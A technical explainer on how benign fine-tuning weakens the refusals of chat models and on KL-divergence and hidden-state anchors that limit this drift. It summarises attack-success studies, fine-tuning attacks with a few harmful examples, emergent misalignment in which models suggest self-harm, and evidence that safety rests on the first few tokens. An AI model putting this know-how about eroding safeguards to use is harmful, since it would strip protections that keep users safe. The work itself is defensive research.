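# Anchoring fine-tuned models to the aligned model's representations and output distribution

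## Why harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusals, and what an anchor is

Chat models such as Meta's Llama and OpenAI's GPT refuse most plainly harmful requests because their developers trained them to. Businesses and researchers often fine-tune such a model, training it further on their own data to improve it at a task such as customer support or programming. Fine-tuning can weaken the refusals even when the new data contain nothing harmful. One family of remedies adds a penalty, called an anchor, to the training objective. The penalty grows as the model departs from the safety-trained version it started from.

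### From next-token prediction to refusals

A language model is a neural network that predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Given the text so far, it computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. To produce an answer, the software picks a token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

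Nearly all current models are transformers, which process text in a stack of layers. Each layer produces a vector, called the hidden state, for each token position. The model multiplies the final layer's hidden state by a matrix to get the logits, which are scores for each possible next token. A shift in the hidden state at the end of a prompt can therefore change the first word of the answer.

A model pretrained on a huge body of text can plausibly continue any text, harmful or not. Developers then give it safety training, using example answers that include refusals and reinforcement learning from human feedback, which raises the probability of the kinds of answers people prefer. After this training, the model assigns a high probability to the opening words of a refusal when it receives a harmful request. Much of the effect of safety training is on those first few tokens, a weakness researchers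 call shallow safety alignment.

Fine-tuning starts from the safety-trained model and a set of prompts *x* with target answers *y*. The usual objective is the cross-entropy loss:

$$L_{\text{task}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\sum_t \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big]$$

θ stands for the model's weights, and each term is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the next token of the target answer. A token with probability 0.5 adds 0.69 to the total, and one with probability 0.9 adds 0.11. Training adjusts the weights to reduce this total. Full fine-tuning adjusts all the weights, while LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes the original weights and trains small matrices that it adds to them, which takes far less memory. Below, "standard fine-tuning" means training on this loss with no anchor.

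Fine-tuning is benign when the data contain no harmful examples and the purpose is harmless. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adds the important condition that the data contain no demonstrations of refusal either.

### The first demonstration

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, were the first to show that harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusals. They trained GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat for one pass over Alpaca and over Dolly, two public collections of everyday instructions with helpful answers. They then gave each model 330 harmful instructions from 11 categories that the developers' usage policies prohibit, and GPT-4 scored the harmfulness of each answer from 1 to 5. After Alpaca, the share of answers with the worst score rose from 5.5% to 31.8% in GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% in Llama-2.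 Dolly did somewhat less damage. The Llama-2 runs used Meta's recommended settings; higher learning rates and smaller batches generally made the model's answers more harmful.

The paper is better known for its attacks, in which fine-tuning on ten openly harmful examples raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate on the same measure to 88.8%. Benign fine-tuning does less damage but is harder to guard against, because the training data contains nothing harmful to filter out. Qi and colleagues also mixed safety examples, which are harmful requests paired with refusals, into Alpaca. With 250 to 1,000 of them, GPT-3.5 Turbo still gave the worst kind of answer to about 20% to 22% of the harmful instructions, roughly four times its rate before fine-tuning.

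### How much the harm varies

Most later work reports an attack success rate, which is the share of harmful test prompts that get a harmful answer. Papers use different prompts and judges, so a rate can be compared with others in the same paper but not reliably with rates from other papers.

Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) conducted the widest recent survey of benign fine-tuning in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*. They produced 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models with 8 to 32 billion parameters and tested each on 288 harmful requests, using a language model as judge. Attack success rose by at least ten points in 84 of the 138 versions. In one example, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refuses a request for instructions on robbing a bank. After LoRA training on 1,600 Alpaca examples, it begins its answer with advice on planning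 the robbery. If it instead receives the same amount of training on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it still refuses.

The table gives their attack success rates in percent for those two datasets under LoRA, as the range over three random seeds.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After Alpaca | After GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.7 | 34.4–59.0 | 0.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.1 | 24.7–26.4 | 2.8–3.5 |
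| Ministral-8B | 24.3 | 63.5–67.7 | 21.9–25.0 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 7.3 | 18.1–23.6 | 4.5–5.9 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 1.0 | 19.4–29.2 | 24.3–35.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 1.4 | 16.3–24.0 | 0.7–1.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.1 | 13.2–21.9 | 0.3–1.0 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.7 | 16.7–21.9 | 1.0–2.1 |

General instruction data weakened refusals in every model, while mathematics data did so only in OLMo-2-13B. The training method also mattered. Full fine-tuning of Llama-3.1-8B on instruction data gave rates of 54% to 84%, compared with 34% to 59% with LoRA. Even with the same model and dataset, results from the three random seeds differed by a median of 5 points and by as much as 26, so a single safe run is weak evidence that the recipe is safe.

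Experiments disagree on whether narrow, task-style data are harmless. *RefusalGuard* (2026), which proposes a defence, reports substantial safety loss after plain LoRA training on GSM8K in Gemma-2-2B and in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model that Cao and colleagues found unharmed. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, trained two small models on 100 GSM8K problems and had a judge score their answers to harmful requests from 1 to 5. Under LoRA, the average rose from 1.24 to 3.63 for Qwen3-1.7B but barely changed for Llama-3.2-3B (1.11 before, 1.10 after). Nobody has reconciled these results, so for now the type of data is a poor reason to skip the safety test.

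The effect of harmless fine-tuning also varies with the language of the training data. Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, translated 1,000 harmless English examples into eight other languages and trained six small models on each version. After training in Portuguese, Gemma-3-4B complied with four times as many harmful Portuguese prompts as before, while training in English hardly changed its behaviour on English prompts. In some models, compliance with harmful prompts fell. Qwen3-0.6B complied with 83.2% of harmful English prompts at the start and 36.5% after training in Hindi. But it also complied with fewer harmless requests, and the researchers suspect that it was breaking down, so the lower attack success rate may not mean that the model became safer.

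Harmless fine-tuning can also weaken refusals in a language that the training data doesn't include. Nikkumbh, Kang and Pham (2026), in *Lost in Refusal*, fine-tuned Tiny Aya Global, a multilingual model with 3.35 billion parameters, on 1,800 harmless rows in English, Korean and Chinese. An automatic safety classifier flagged 5.2% of the model's Korean answers to harmful prompts before fine-tuning and 17.9% after. They detected no change in English, so a team that checked this model only in English would have missed the problem. When they trained on English and Chinese alone, the Korean rate was still about 18%. The classifier overstated the rise. Three native speakers from outside the team, who did not know which version of the model had written each answer, each found a rise only about 40% to 75% as large.

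### Why the task loss leaves refusals unprotected

The cross-entropy loss depends only on the probabilities the model gives to the target answers in the training set. If an update halves the chance that the model refuses the bank-robbery request but leaves those probabilities unchanged, the loss stays the same, because that request is not in the training set. Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026) note in *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* that standard fine-tuning has no explicit constraint that keeps the model near its starting point.

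A model uses the same weights for all prompts, so an update that makes it more likely to open with a direct answer to harmless requests can do the same for harmful ones. Datasets like Alpaca encourage direct answers because every example is a request followed by an answer that fulfils it. That is probably part of why instruction data weaken refusals more than mathematics problems do in most models, though it does not explain the results for OLMo-2-13B.

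If the loss doesn't constrain other behaviour, we would expect fine-tuning to improve some of it and worsen some, and it does. Elcock and colleagues trained four models on mathematics and programming and measured 15 aspects of alignment, from refusal to sycophancy. Scores improved in 28 of the 60 combinations of model and measure, worsened in 30 and stayed the same in 2. They moved by about 5 percentage points on average.

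Careful data selection does not stop fine-tuning from weakening refusals either. Guo and colleagues compared subsets of examples whose gradients (the directions in which they push the weights) conflict strongly with safety, subsets with low conflict, and random subsets. All of them broke refusals to a similar degree, although some earlier work had blamed a minority of high-conflict examples. In the worst case, 100 benign examples raised attack success from near zero to 85.7% on HEx-PHI, a set of harmful instructions, as judged by a language model.

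The effect of fine-tuning on refusals depends on the direction of the weight change, not just its size. Nikkumbh and colleagues built two random weight changes as large as the one their fine-tuning had produced. Neither detectably raised the rate of flagged Korean answers, while the real update raised it by 14 points.

Springer and colleagues give a geometric explanation of how fine-tuning on an unrelated task can weaken refusals. They argue that refusal is sensitive to weight changes along only a few of billions of directions, so an update for such a task should start out almost perpendicular to them. But the gradient turns as the weights move, and the curvature of the task loss can bend the path into the sensitive directions. The displacement along them then grows with the square of training time, and the damage to refusal grows with the square of the displacement, so early in training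 the damage grows at least as fast as the fourth power of time. The proof assumes that this bending occurs, and measuring it directly in a large model takes too much computation. An easier-to-compute proxy, the overlap between the weight change and the sensitive directions, separated most of the dangerous datasets from the safe ones under full fine-tuning but not under LoRA.

Fine-tuned models still seem to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, even when their refusals weaken. Cao and colleagues trained a linear classifier to make this distinction from each original model's hidden states, then applied it unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. At the last token of the request, it worked as well as before in all 138 versions. At the last token before the answer, the distance between the two classes shrank to a median of 38% of its original size in models whose refusals had weakened,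 compared with 87% in models whose refusals had held. Guo and colleagues similarly conclude, from other evidence, that the internal signal for refusal survives but the signal for compliance overtakes it in the late layers. This is encouraging because preserving refusals requires protecting a link between recognition and response, which a penalty can target, rather than a whole body of knowledge.

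### The anchored loss

An anchor supplies the missing term. Its general form is

total loss = task loss + λ × distance(fine-tuned model, aligned reference model, measured on anchor prompts)

The aligned reference model is a frozen copy of the safety-trained model from which fine-tuning starts. Anchor prompts are the inputs on which training compares the fine-tuned model with this copy. Drift is the measured distance between the two models, whether in outputs, hidden states or weights. The penalty strength λ sets the weight of drift relative to task loss; at λ = 0 the formula reduces to standard fine-tuning. If the anchor prompts include the bank-robbery request, an update that halves the chance of refusing it now raises the loss.

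At the first step of fine-tuning, the model is identical to the aligned reference. The distance between them is zero, its minimum, so a smooth anchor has zero gradient. The anchor starts to affect training only once the model has drifted, and training then balances the task against closeness to the reference, so the anchor limits drift but doesn't prevent it.

The idea is as old as the problem. Among their policy suggestions, Qi and colleagues proposed that a model's licence might require "a KL regularizer with a certain weight and set of red-teaming prompts". KL divergence is a measure, in units called nats, of how far one probability distribution is from another, and its value depends on the order in which one takes the two. Springer and colleagues later gave a formal reason to use it. If the reference model already answers ideally, the alignment lost in fine-tuning equals

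$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{alignment prompts}}\big[\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\big)\big]$$

where π stands for each model's distribution over answers. The average runs over the prompts where alignment matters, which may look nothing like the task data. Elcock and colleagues used an anchor that differs on both counts: it takes the two distributions in the opposite order and compares them on the prompts of the fine-tuning set. Both are instances of the general formula, and they penalise different things.

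Someone who wants to use an anchor therefore has five decisions to make, best taken in this order.

1. What to compare. The candidates are output probabilities, hidden states and weights. A penalty on hidden states can cover the whole vector or only a part tied to safety, such as the refusal direction, which is the difference between the average hidden states on harmful and on harmless prompts, scaled to length one. A penalty on weights needs no prompts.
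2. Which prompts to compare on. Harmful requests bear most directly on refusal, but a model held in place only there may start to refuse harmless requests that resemble them. The results in Korean are a reason to think about languages as well.
3. Which model to use as the reference. The obvious choice is the starting model, but an anchor preserves its faults along with its virtues. Ministral-8B complied with 24.3% of harmful requests before any fine-tuning, and a perfect anchor would keep it there.
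4. How strong to make the penalty. If λ is too small, the refusals erode anyway; if it is too large, the model fails to learn the task.
5. When to apply it. In the runs of Cao and colleagues that ended with weakened refusals, attack success had risen by a median of 9 points after 25 of the 200 training steps, out of an eventual 22. An anchor that comes in late has that much to undo.

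## Penalising divergence from the aligned model's output distribution

The most direct anchor penalises changes in output probabilities. At each token of a training answer, the penalty grows with the KL divergence between the next-token probabilities of the model in training and those of the aligned reference model. The idea comes from reinforcement learning. In *Lecture 10* of a course on post-training, Lambert traces it to 2017 work on dialogue agents. It later became a standard part of reinforcement learning from human feedback.

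### The penalty at one token

For two probability distributions P and Q over the vocabulary, the KL divergence is

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_v P(v)\,\ln\frac{P(v)}{Q(v)}$$

It is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise. The anchor computes it at every position of the training answer and takes the average:

$$L_{\text{anchor}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

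Both models receive the prompt *x* and the first *t* − 1 tokens of the training answer, and each gives its probabilities for token *t*. This is called teacher forcing. Neither model has to sample an answer, so the penalty adds only one forward pass per batch. The divergence of one model from another over whole answers equals the sum of the per-token divergences, averaged over answers sampled from the first model. Training answers usually come from somewhere else, so the teacher-forced average generally differs from this divergence and compares the models partly on text that neither would have produced.

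Suppose the vocabulary had only three tokens, and that the prompt is a harmful request. Fine-tuning has moved some probability from refusing to complying.

| Next token | Aligned model | Fine-tuned model | Term in KL(aligned‖fine-tuned) | Term in KL(fine-tuned‖aligned) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starts a refusal | 0.90 | 0.50 | +0.529 | −0.294 |
| Starts a harmful answer | 0.05 | 0.40 | −0.104 | +0.832 |
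| Anything else | 0.05 | 0.10 | −0.035 | +0.069 |
| Total, in nats | | | 0.39 | 0.61 |

### What each order punishes

KL divergence weights the log-ratios by the probabilities of the model named first. When the aligned model is first, nearly all the penalty comes from the refusal that the fine-tuned model has partly lost. When the fine-tuned model is first, nearly all of it comes from the harmful answer that this model has gained. Most papers treat the aligned model as the target, so they call the first order forward KL and the second reverse KL.

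The difference grows as the models move apart. If the refusal's probability falls towards zero, the aligned-to-fine-tuned penalty rises without limit. The fine-tuned-to-aligned penalty can never exceed 3.0 nats in this example, because the aligned model gives every token a probability of at least 0.05. That penalty becomes large only when the fine-tuned model gives high probability to something that has almost none under the aligned model.

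Training responds to the gradient of the penalty, so it helps to look at that too. *LEAF-OPD* (2026), a paper on distillation (training one model to match another's outputs), derives it for the logit of a token *k*. For the aligned-to-fine-tuned order the gradient is simply

$$p_\theta(k) - p_{\text{ref}}(k)$$

and for the fine-tuned-to-aligned order it is

$$p_\theta(k)\Big[\ln\frac{p_\theta(k)}{p_{\text{ref}}(k)} - \mathrm{KL}(p_\theta\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}})\Big]$$

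In the example, the upward pull on the refusal token is 0.40 in the first order and 0.60 in the second, so the fine-tuned-to-aligned penalty initially protects the refusal more strongly. If the refusal's probability then falls to 0.01 and the harmful answer's rises to 0.89, the pull becomes 0.89 in the first order but only 0.07 in the second, because the second formula multiplies each token's pull by that token's current probability, which is now close to zero for the refusal. The second order even pushes "anything else" up by 0.19, more than the refusal, although that token already has twice its original probability. A fine-tuned-to-aligned penalty can therefore resist early drift well but be poor at restoring a refusal once its probability is close to zero.

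Distillation experiments are consistent with this. *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) taught Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct recent news by matching it to a teacher distribution. The student initially gave the new facts almost no probability, and accuracy reached 38% with the teacher-to-student order but only 11% with the reverse. On a tool-use task that the model could already partly do, the gap was smaller, 66% against 56%. *LEAF-OPD* likewise reports that the teacher-to-student order does better when the useful supervision is in the early tokens, where much of a refusal also occurs. Both papers used the divergence to teach the model something new, whereas an anchor has to preserve what the model already does, so the results apply to anchoring only as far as the gradient argument does.

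Another body of work compares how much forgetting each direction of the divergence causes. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) modelled old and new knowledge as two bell curves. With a single-peaked model, learning the new task in the forward direction lost 0.64 of the old performance, against 0.70 in the reverse direction. With a model that could have several peaks, the reverse direction forgot less. These results do not settle which direction to use for a penalty that points back at the old model, because the divergence in them is measured against the new task's distribution and serves as the task loss.

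None of these experiments compares how well the two orders of the divergence preserve refusals, and published anchors use both. *Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2025) uses the divergence from the aligned model to the fine-tuned model, computed on safety data.

 

Elcock and colleagues take the divergence in the opposite order, as is usual for the penalty in reinforcement learning. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) uses the divergence to measure drift and adds no penalty. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2026), the largest comparison of defences, does not specify the order.

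| Work | Order | Text on which it compares the models |
|---|---|---|
| Springer and colleagues (theory) | aligned to fine-tuned | prompts where alignment matters |
| *Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* | aligned to fine-tuned | safety data |
| Shenfeld and colleagues (measurement only) | aligned to fine-tuned | data of the new task |
| Elcock and colleagues | fine-tuned to aligned | the fine-tuning data |
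| Reinforcement learning, as Lambert describes it | fine-tuned to aligned | the model's own samples |
| Kaczér and colleagues | not spelled out | the fine-tuning data |

The order is easy to get wrong in code. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* calls PyTorch's `F.kl_div` with the reference model's log-probabilities first and the trained model's second. PyTorch treats the second argument as the distribution on the left of the formula, so the call computes the fine-tuned-to-aligned divergence. It also uses the `batchmean` option, which divides only by the size of the array's first dimension. If that dimension indexes answers, the function sums the divergence over each answer's tokens instead of averaging it, so long answers get a far stronger penalty at the same λ.

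### A stress test with harmful training data

Kaczér and colleagues tested the penalty against emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on harmful material from one narrow field gives harmful answers to unrelated questions. For example, a model trained on code with hidden vulnerabilities may suggest self-harm when a user asks an everyday lifestyle question. This is a stress test because the training data are harmful. It measures bad answers to ordinary questions rather than refusals of harmful requests.

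They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-32B with LoRA for one pass over each of four datasets, which teach harmful behaviour in programming, law, medicine and security. GPT-4o-mini then scored the answers to general questions for alignment and coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence.

The KL penalty used the fine-tuning data as anchor prompts, with λ = 0.1. A second anchor, LDIFS, penalised the squared distance between the hidden states of the fine-tuned and aligned models at every fifth layer and every token position. The main alternative to an anchor was interleaving, which mixes ordinary helpful examples into the training data (here, 5% extra). A refined version selects the examples that most clearly distinguish an aligned model from deliberately misaligned models, and drops refusals. The table gives the percentage of the 7B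 model's answers to general questions that were misaligned, which was 0.1% before fine-tuning.

| Training data | No defence | KL penalty | Hidden-state distance | Random interleaving | Selected interleaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 4.0 | 0.4 | 3.6 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Legal | 25.3 | 3.0 | 26.8 | 2.3 | 0.8 |
| Medical | 19.8 | 1.6 | 20.2 | 4.4 | 1.5 |
| Security | 26.3 | 2.0 | 24.4 | 1.4 | 1.3 |

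The KL penalty removed about 91% of the broad misalignment on average. It also kept the answers coherent, with at most 1.8% incoherent, compared with 11% to 23% after training without a defence and 11% to 15% with selected interleaving. In the 32B model, it cut misalignment by about 93%, from 35–41% to 3–6% on the three datasets other than code, and to zero on code. In that model, it did better than selected interleaving at the same 5% of added data on every dataset except the legal one, but interleaving did better with more data.

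The KL penalty also weakened learning of what the training data were meant to teach. Kaczér and colleagues asked each model questions from the field it was trained on, where a harmful answer shows that it learned from the data. The penalty roughly halved the number of harmful answers from the 7B model, while interleaving barely changed it. This suggests that the penalty limits learning in general, not just the harmful part.

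The hidden-state distance penalty had almost no effect, and raising its λ from 0.01 to 1.0 made no clear difference. The model also still learned the narrow task, which is what one would expect if the penalty was too weak relative to the task loss at every strength tested. These results therefore don't rule out anchoring hidden states as a method.

The latest version of the paper also covers two defences that push the model towards bad behaviour during training, so that it does less to build that behaviour into the weights. One adds an "evil" direction to the hidden states, and the other adds a system prompt telling the model to be malicious. Adding the direction reduced misalignment in the 7B model to between 0.1% and 1.8%. The 2025 version included SafeLoRA, which adjusts the weights after training, but 15.6% of answers on the security data and 19.7% on the legal data were still misaligned.

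These percentages come from single runs on a benchmark with a known weakness. *When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?* found, on Qwen2.5 models of the same two sizes, that longer test prompts substantially change the measured rate. The gap between the KL penalty and no defence is large enough to take seriously, but the gaps between the KL penalty and interleaving are too small.

### Why it can block a new task

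Kaczér and colleagues then trained on harmless tasks. In the first, OpSwap, the model simplifies arithmetic expressions whose operators have changed meaning. If + and × trade places, (4 + 2) × (4 ÷ 2) − 2 comes to 8 instead of 10. In the 2025 version, standard fine-tuning reached 30% to 38% exact matches on the three levels with changed operators. With the KL penalty, the scores were 0%, 1% and 0%, the same as the untrained model's. On the level with ordinary arithmetic, the penalised model scored 48% and standard fine-tuning 37%. The hidden-state distance and interleaving hardly affected scores on any level.

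The reason is that the task loss and the penalty want different tokens. After "4 + 2 =", the training data call for 8 and the aligned model is nearly certain of 6. With the aligned-to-fine-tuned order, the total loss at that token is lowest when

$$p_\theta(k) = \frac{\mathbb{1}[k = \text{target}] + \lambda\,p_{\text{ref}}(k)}{1+\lambda}$$

which is a weighted average of the training label and the aligned model's probabilities. If the aligned model gives 6 a probability of 0.99, then at λ = 0.1 the new answer can still reach 0.91. At λ = 1 the two answers come out almost level, at about 0.50 each, and beyond that the old one wins.

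The fine-tuned-to-aligned order penalises learning a task like this more heavily. If the aligned model gives 8 a probability of 0.0001, the best compromise gives it 0.89 at λ = 0.1 but only 0.14 at λ = 1, and both values fall further as the aligned model's probability for 8 gets smaller. In the other order, the best compromise hardly depends on the aligned model's probability for 8.

By this calculation, a λ of 0.1 should have slowed learning on OpSwap without preventing it. The scaling problem described above may explain the zeros. If the code summed the divergence over a 50-token answer but averaged the task loss, a nominal λ of 0.1 would act like 5, and the penalty would easily keep the model on the old arithmetic. The paper's formula doesn't settle this, so it is safer to check how the released code averages before copying its λ.

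The result was different on a more realistic task, answering questions in Faroese. The untrained model got every question wrong, but it scored 44.6% after fine-tuning with the penalty and 41.6% after standard fine-tuning, a difference the researchers say may be noise. So a starting score of zero does not mean the penalty will prevent the model from learning a task. In Faroese, the untrained model's probability was probably spread over many answers, whereas in arithmetic most of it was on a wrong answer. To check for the arithmetic problem before training, one can run the aligned model over the training answers and look for tokens to which it gives almost no probability.

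A penalty that is too strong can stop a model from learning even ordinary tasks. Kaczér and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on GSM8K with reinforcement learning. Without a KL penalty, its accuracy on 100 test problems rose from 66% to 91%. It reached 88% with a penalty of 0.1 and 78% with 0.3, but with 1.0 it ended at 61%, lower than before training.

### The penalty under harmless training data

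Elcock and colleagues provide evidence closer to the main case, because they trained on harmless data. They trained all the weights of Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B on mathematics problems (MATH) and on programming problems (TACO). They repeated each run with three penalty strengths and computed the divergence over the full vocabulary at each position, which took so much memory that they had to cut the number of examples per processor from four to one.

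Across the two models and two datasets, the individual alignment measures give 112 comparisons with the starting model. A statistical test was used to classify each measure as shifted, within 5 percentage points of its starting value, or inconclusive.

| λ | Shifted | Within 5 points | Undecided | Average drift (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (standard fine-tuning) | 32 | 33 | 47 | 4.68 |
| 0.05 | 33 | 30 | 49 | 4.26 |
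| 0.10 | 27 | 35 | 50 | 3.80 |
| 0.50 | 13 | 46 | 53 | 2.29 |

The weakest penalty reduced drift only slightly, and the strongest roughly halved it. Reinforcement learning on the same tasks caused even less drift, averaging 1.5 points across the study's four models, compared with 5.0 for standard fine-tuning. Each configuration ran only once, and the sweep does not show how much the stronger penalty reduced mathematical or programming skill.

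The drift figure and the penalty both count changes in either direction. Where standard fine-tuning had improved a measure, a larger λ also pulled it back towards its starting value. If fine-tuning would make a model more truthful, for example, the anchor is likely to work against that improvement.

The results are weaker evidence about refusals, because the totals combine them with measures such as sycophancy and stereotyping. The most specific figure is the distance between the average hidden states for harmful and harmless prompts. In Qwen2.5-3B after mathematics training, this distance was 87% of its original size at λ = 0.05 and 92% at higher strengths, a small improvement.

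### Harmful prompts are missing from the penalty

The main weakness of this penalty is that it compares the models only on the user's training data. In benign fine-tuning, those data contain no harmful prompts, so the penalty doesn't measure whether the model still refuses them. If an update makes the model help with a bank robbery but doesn't change its answers to the training prompts, neither the penalty nor the task loss increases.

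Any protection of refusals must therefore come from generalisation. Holding the shared weights in place for the training prompts may also hold them in place for harmful ones. Shenfeld and colleagues give the best reason to expect this. They trained small image classifiers on one task and measured how much of another task they forgot. The divergence from the starting model, measured only on the new task, accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting. When they constructed training labels that solved the new task with the least possible divergence, the classifier forgot less than with any other method they tried.

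The relationship was weaker but still clear in language models. When Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, divergence on the new task accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting. They measured forgetting with tests of knowledge, reasoning, programming and instruction following, but did not test refusals. Refusals may be easier to lose than general knowledge because they depend largely on the first few tokens of a response.

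The penalty's success against emergent misalignment is also only limited evidence that it preserves refusals when the training data is benign. In the emergent misalignment experiments, the training answers were harmful and the aligned model gave them low probability, so the penalty directly opposed learning them. The aligned model does not reject the answers in a set like Alpaca in this way, so there the penalty mostly resists changes in wording and style. Whether that also preserves refusals has to be tested for each model. Similarly, a penalty computed on English and Chinese text does not constrain refusals in Korean, which Nikkumbh and colleagues saw weaken after training on English and Chinese.

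The obvious remedy is to compute the same divergence on safety prompts. Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues tested seven methods against emergent misalignment and related failures, and found that a simple KL penalty on alignment data outperformed more sophisticated methods.

### When to choose it

A KL penalty on the training data suits a team that has no safety prompts, or a provider that fine-tunes models for many customers and wants one default. It needs no extra data and no decision about which behaviours matter. With LoRA, it also needs no second copy of the model, because switching off the added matrices gives back the aligned reference model. It is also a reasonable choice when the aim is to preserve the model's behaviour broadly, not only its refusals.

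The penalty is most needed with general instruction data. In Cao and colleagues' LoRA runs, Alpaca weakened refusals, as did Dolly (in 18 of 21 runs) and Code-Alpaca, a set of programming instructions (in 15 of 21). The penalty should also interfere little with learning from such data, since a chat model already gives similar answers. It has less to offer for narrow mathematics data, where fine-tuning usually left refusals intact.

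The penalty is the wrong choice for a task that redefines something the model already predicts with high confidence, such as new meanings for familiar symbols or a house convention that contradicts common usage. If refusals are the main concern and even a modest set of harmful prompts is available, the penalty should include those prompts. On the present evidence, measuring the divergence from aligned to fine-tuned is the better default, because it pushes harder to restore refusals that have nearly disappeared and leaves more room for answers that are unlikely under the aligned model. With either order, a team still has to test refusals directly once training ends. Kaczér and colleagues also note from earlier work that a little further training without the penalty can bring the misalignment back.

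## Protecting the first tokens of the response

A KL penalty on the training data weights every token of an answer equally. If the first few tokens largely decide whether a model refuses, it may be better to constrain those tokens and let the rest of the answer change. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2025; first released in June 2024) builds a training objective on this idea. It also introduces the term "shallow safety alignment" and presents evidence for the phenomenon.

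### Evidence that refusals depend on the opening

On HEx-PHI's 330 harmful instructions, Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and Gemma-1.1-7B-IT began 96.7% with "I am unable". To test the effect of these openings, Qi and colleagues took the base models, which have had pretraining but no safety training, wrote the start of a refusal into each answer, and let the model continue. As in the 2023 study, an answer counted as harmful if GPT-4 gave it the worst score. The table gives the percentage of harmful answers.

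| Opening supplied | Llama-2-7B base | Gemma-7B base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6 | 85.4 |
| "I apologize" | 14.4 | 14.1 |
| "I cannot" | 16.4 | 8.7 |
| "I am unable" | 8.1 | 3.9 |
| "I cannot fulfill" | 5.4 | 2.7 |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1 | 1.0 |

The safety-trained versions scored 0% and 2.1% without any supplied words, so supplying five words brings a base model close to their level. Pretraining is enough for this effect, because text that starts with a refusal rarely goes on to fulfil the request.

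The researchers then measured where in an answer safety training had changed the models. They had a jailbroken GPT-3.5 Turbo write harmful answers to the 330 instructions, fed these answers to the aligned and base models by teacher forcing, and computed KL(aligned‖base) at each token position. The divergence was far higher over the first few tokens than later on, so once a harmful answer is under way, the aligned model predicts much the same next tokens as a model with no safety training. Llama-2-7B-Chat also gave harmful answers 42.1% of the time when it had to continue from the first 5 tokens of a harmful answer, and 57.0% of the time when it had to continue from the first 40.

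Safety training can end up this shallow because the probability of a whole answer is a product:

$$p(\text{harmful answer}) = p(\text{first token}) \times p(\text{rest} \mid \text{first token})$$

If training pushes the first factor close to zero, the product is close to zero regardless of the second. Ordinary training data rarely affect the second factor. People who write example answers don't start a harmful answer and then refuse halfway through. Reinforcement learning scores answers sampled from the model, and a model that has learned to open with a refusal almost never samples a harmful opening that training could penalize.

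Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, add an explanation based on gradients. A token that the model predicts with near certainty produces almost no gradient. Once "I cannot" is in place, the base model assigns high probability to the rest of the refusal, so most of the learning happens on the first words. Their proof assumes near certainty at later positions, but in Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B the measured probability of the next token rose sharply after the first positions and then levelled off at around 0.5. This supports the weaker claim that gradients shrink along the answer but don't vanish. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) points to a second cause. Early tokens influence every later prediction, so the weights that process them receive gradient from many terms of the loss at once.

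### How harmless data might disturb the opening

Safety training also gives a chat model stock openings for harmless requests, such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!" Task datasets rarely contain these openings. Answers in Samsum, a dataset of chat conversations with summaries, start directly with the summary, and answers in SQL Create Context start directly with a database query. If the aligned model gives the first token of such an answer a probability of 0.001, that token contributes 6.9 to the loss, ten times as much as a token with probability 0.5. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on these two datasets, they found much larger gradients on the first few tokens than on later ones.

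They suggest that when these large early updates make the model unlearn "Sure, I'd be happy to help!" for harmless prompts, they also make it less likely to begin with "I cannot" for harmful ones. Consistent with this, most of the increase in attack success on HEx-PHI in these runs came within the first ten training steps. The rate rose from 1.5% before fine-tuning to 22.1% after ten steps with Samsum and 13.6% with SQL Create Context. After more than 600 steps, it had reached only 25.5% and 14.9%.

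The paper offers this as a hypothesis, and two observations suggest it is not a full explanation. GSM8K answers also begin directly with the working, yet training on them raised attack success only from 1.5% to 3.3%. The damage is also not always so fast. In the runs of Cao and colleagues, most of it typically came after the first 25 steps. A direct test would be to put the stock opening back in front of each training answer and check whether refusals survive.

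### Deriving the objective

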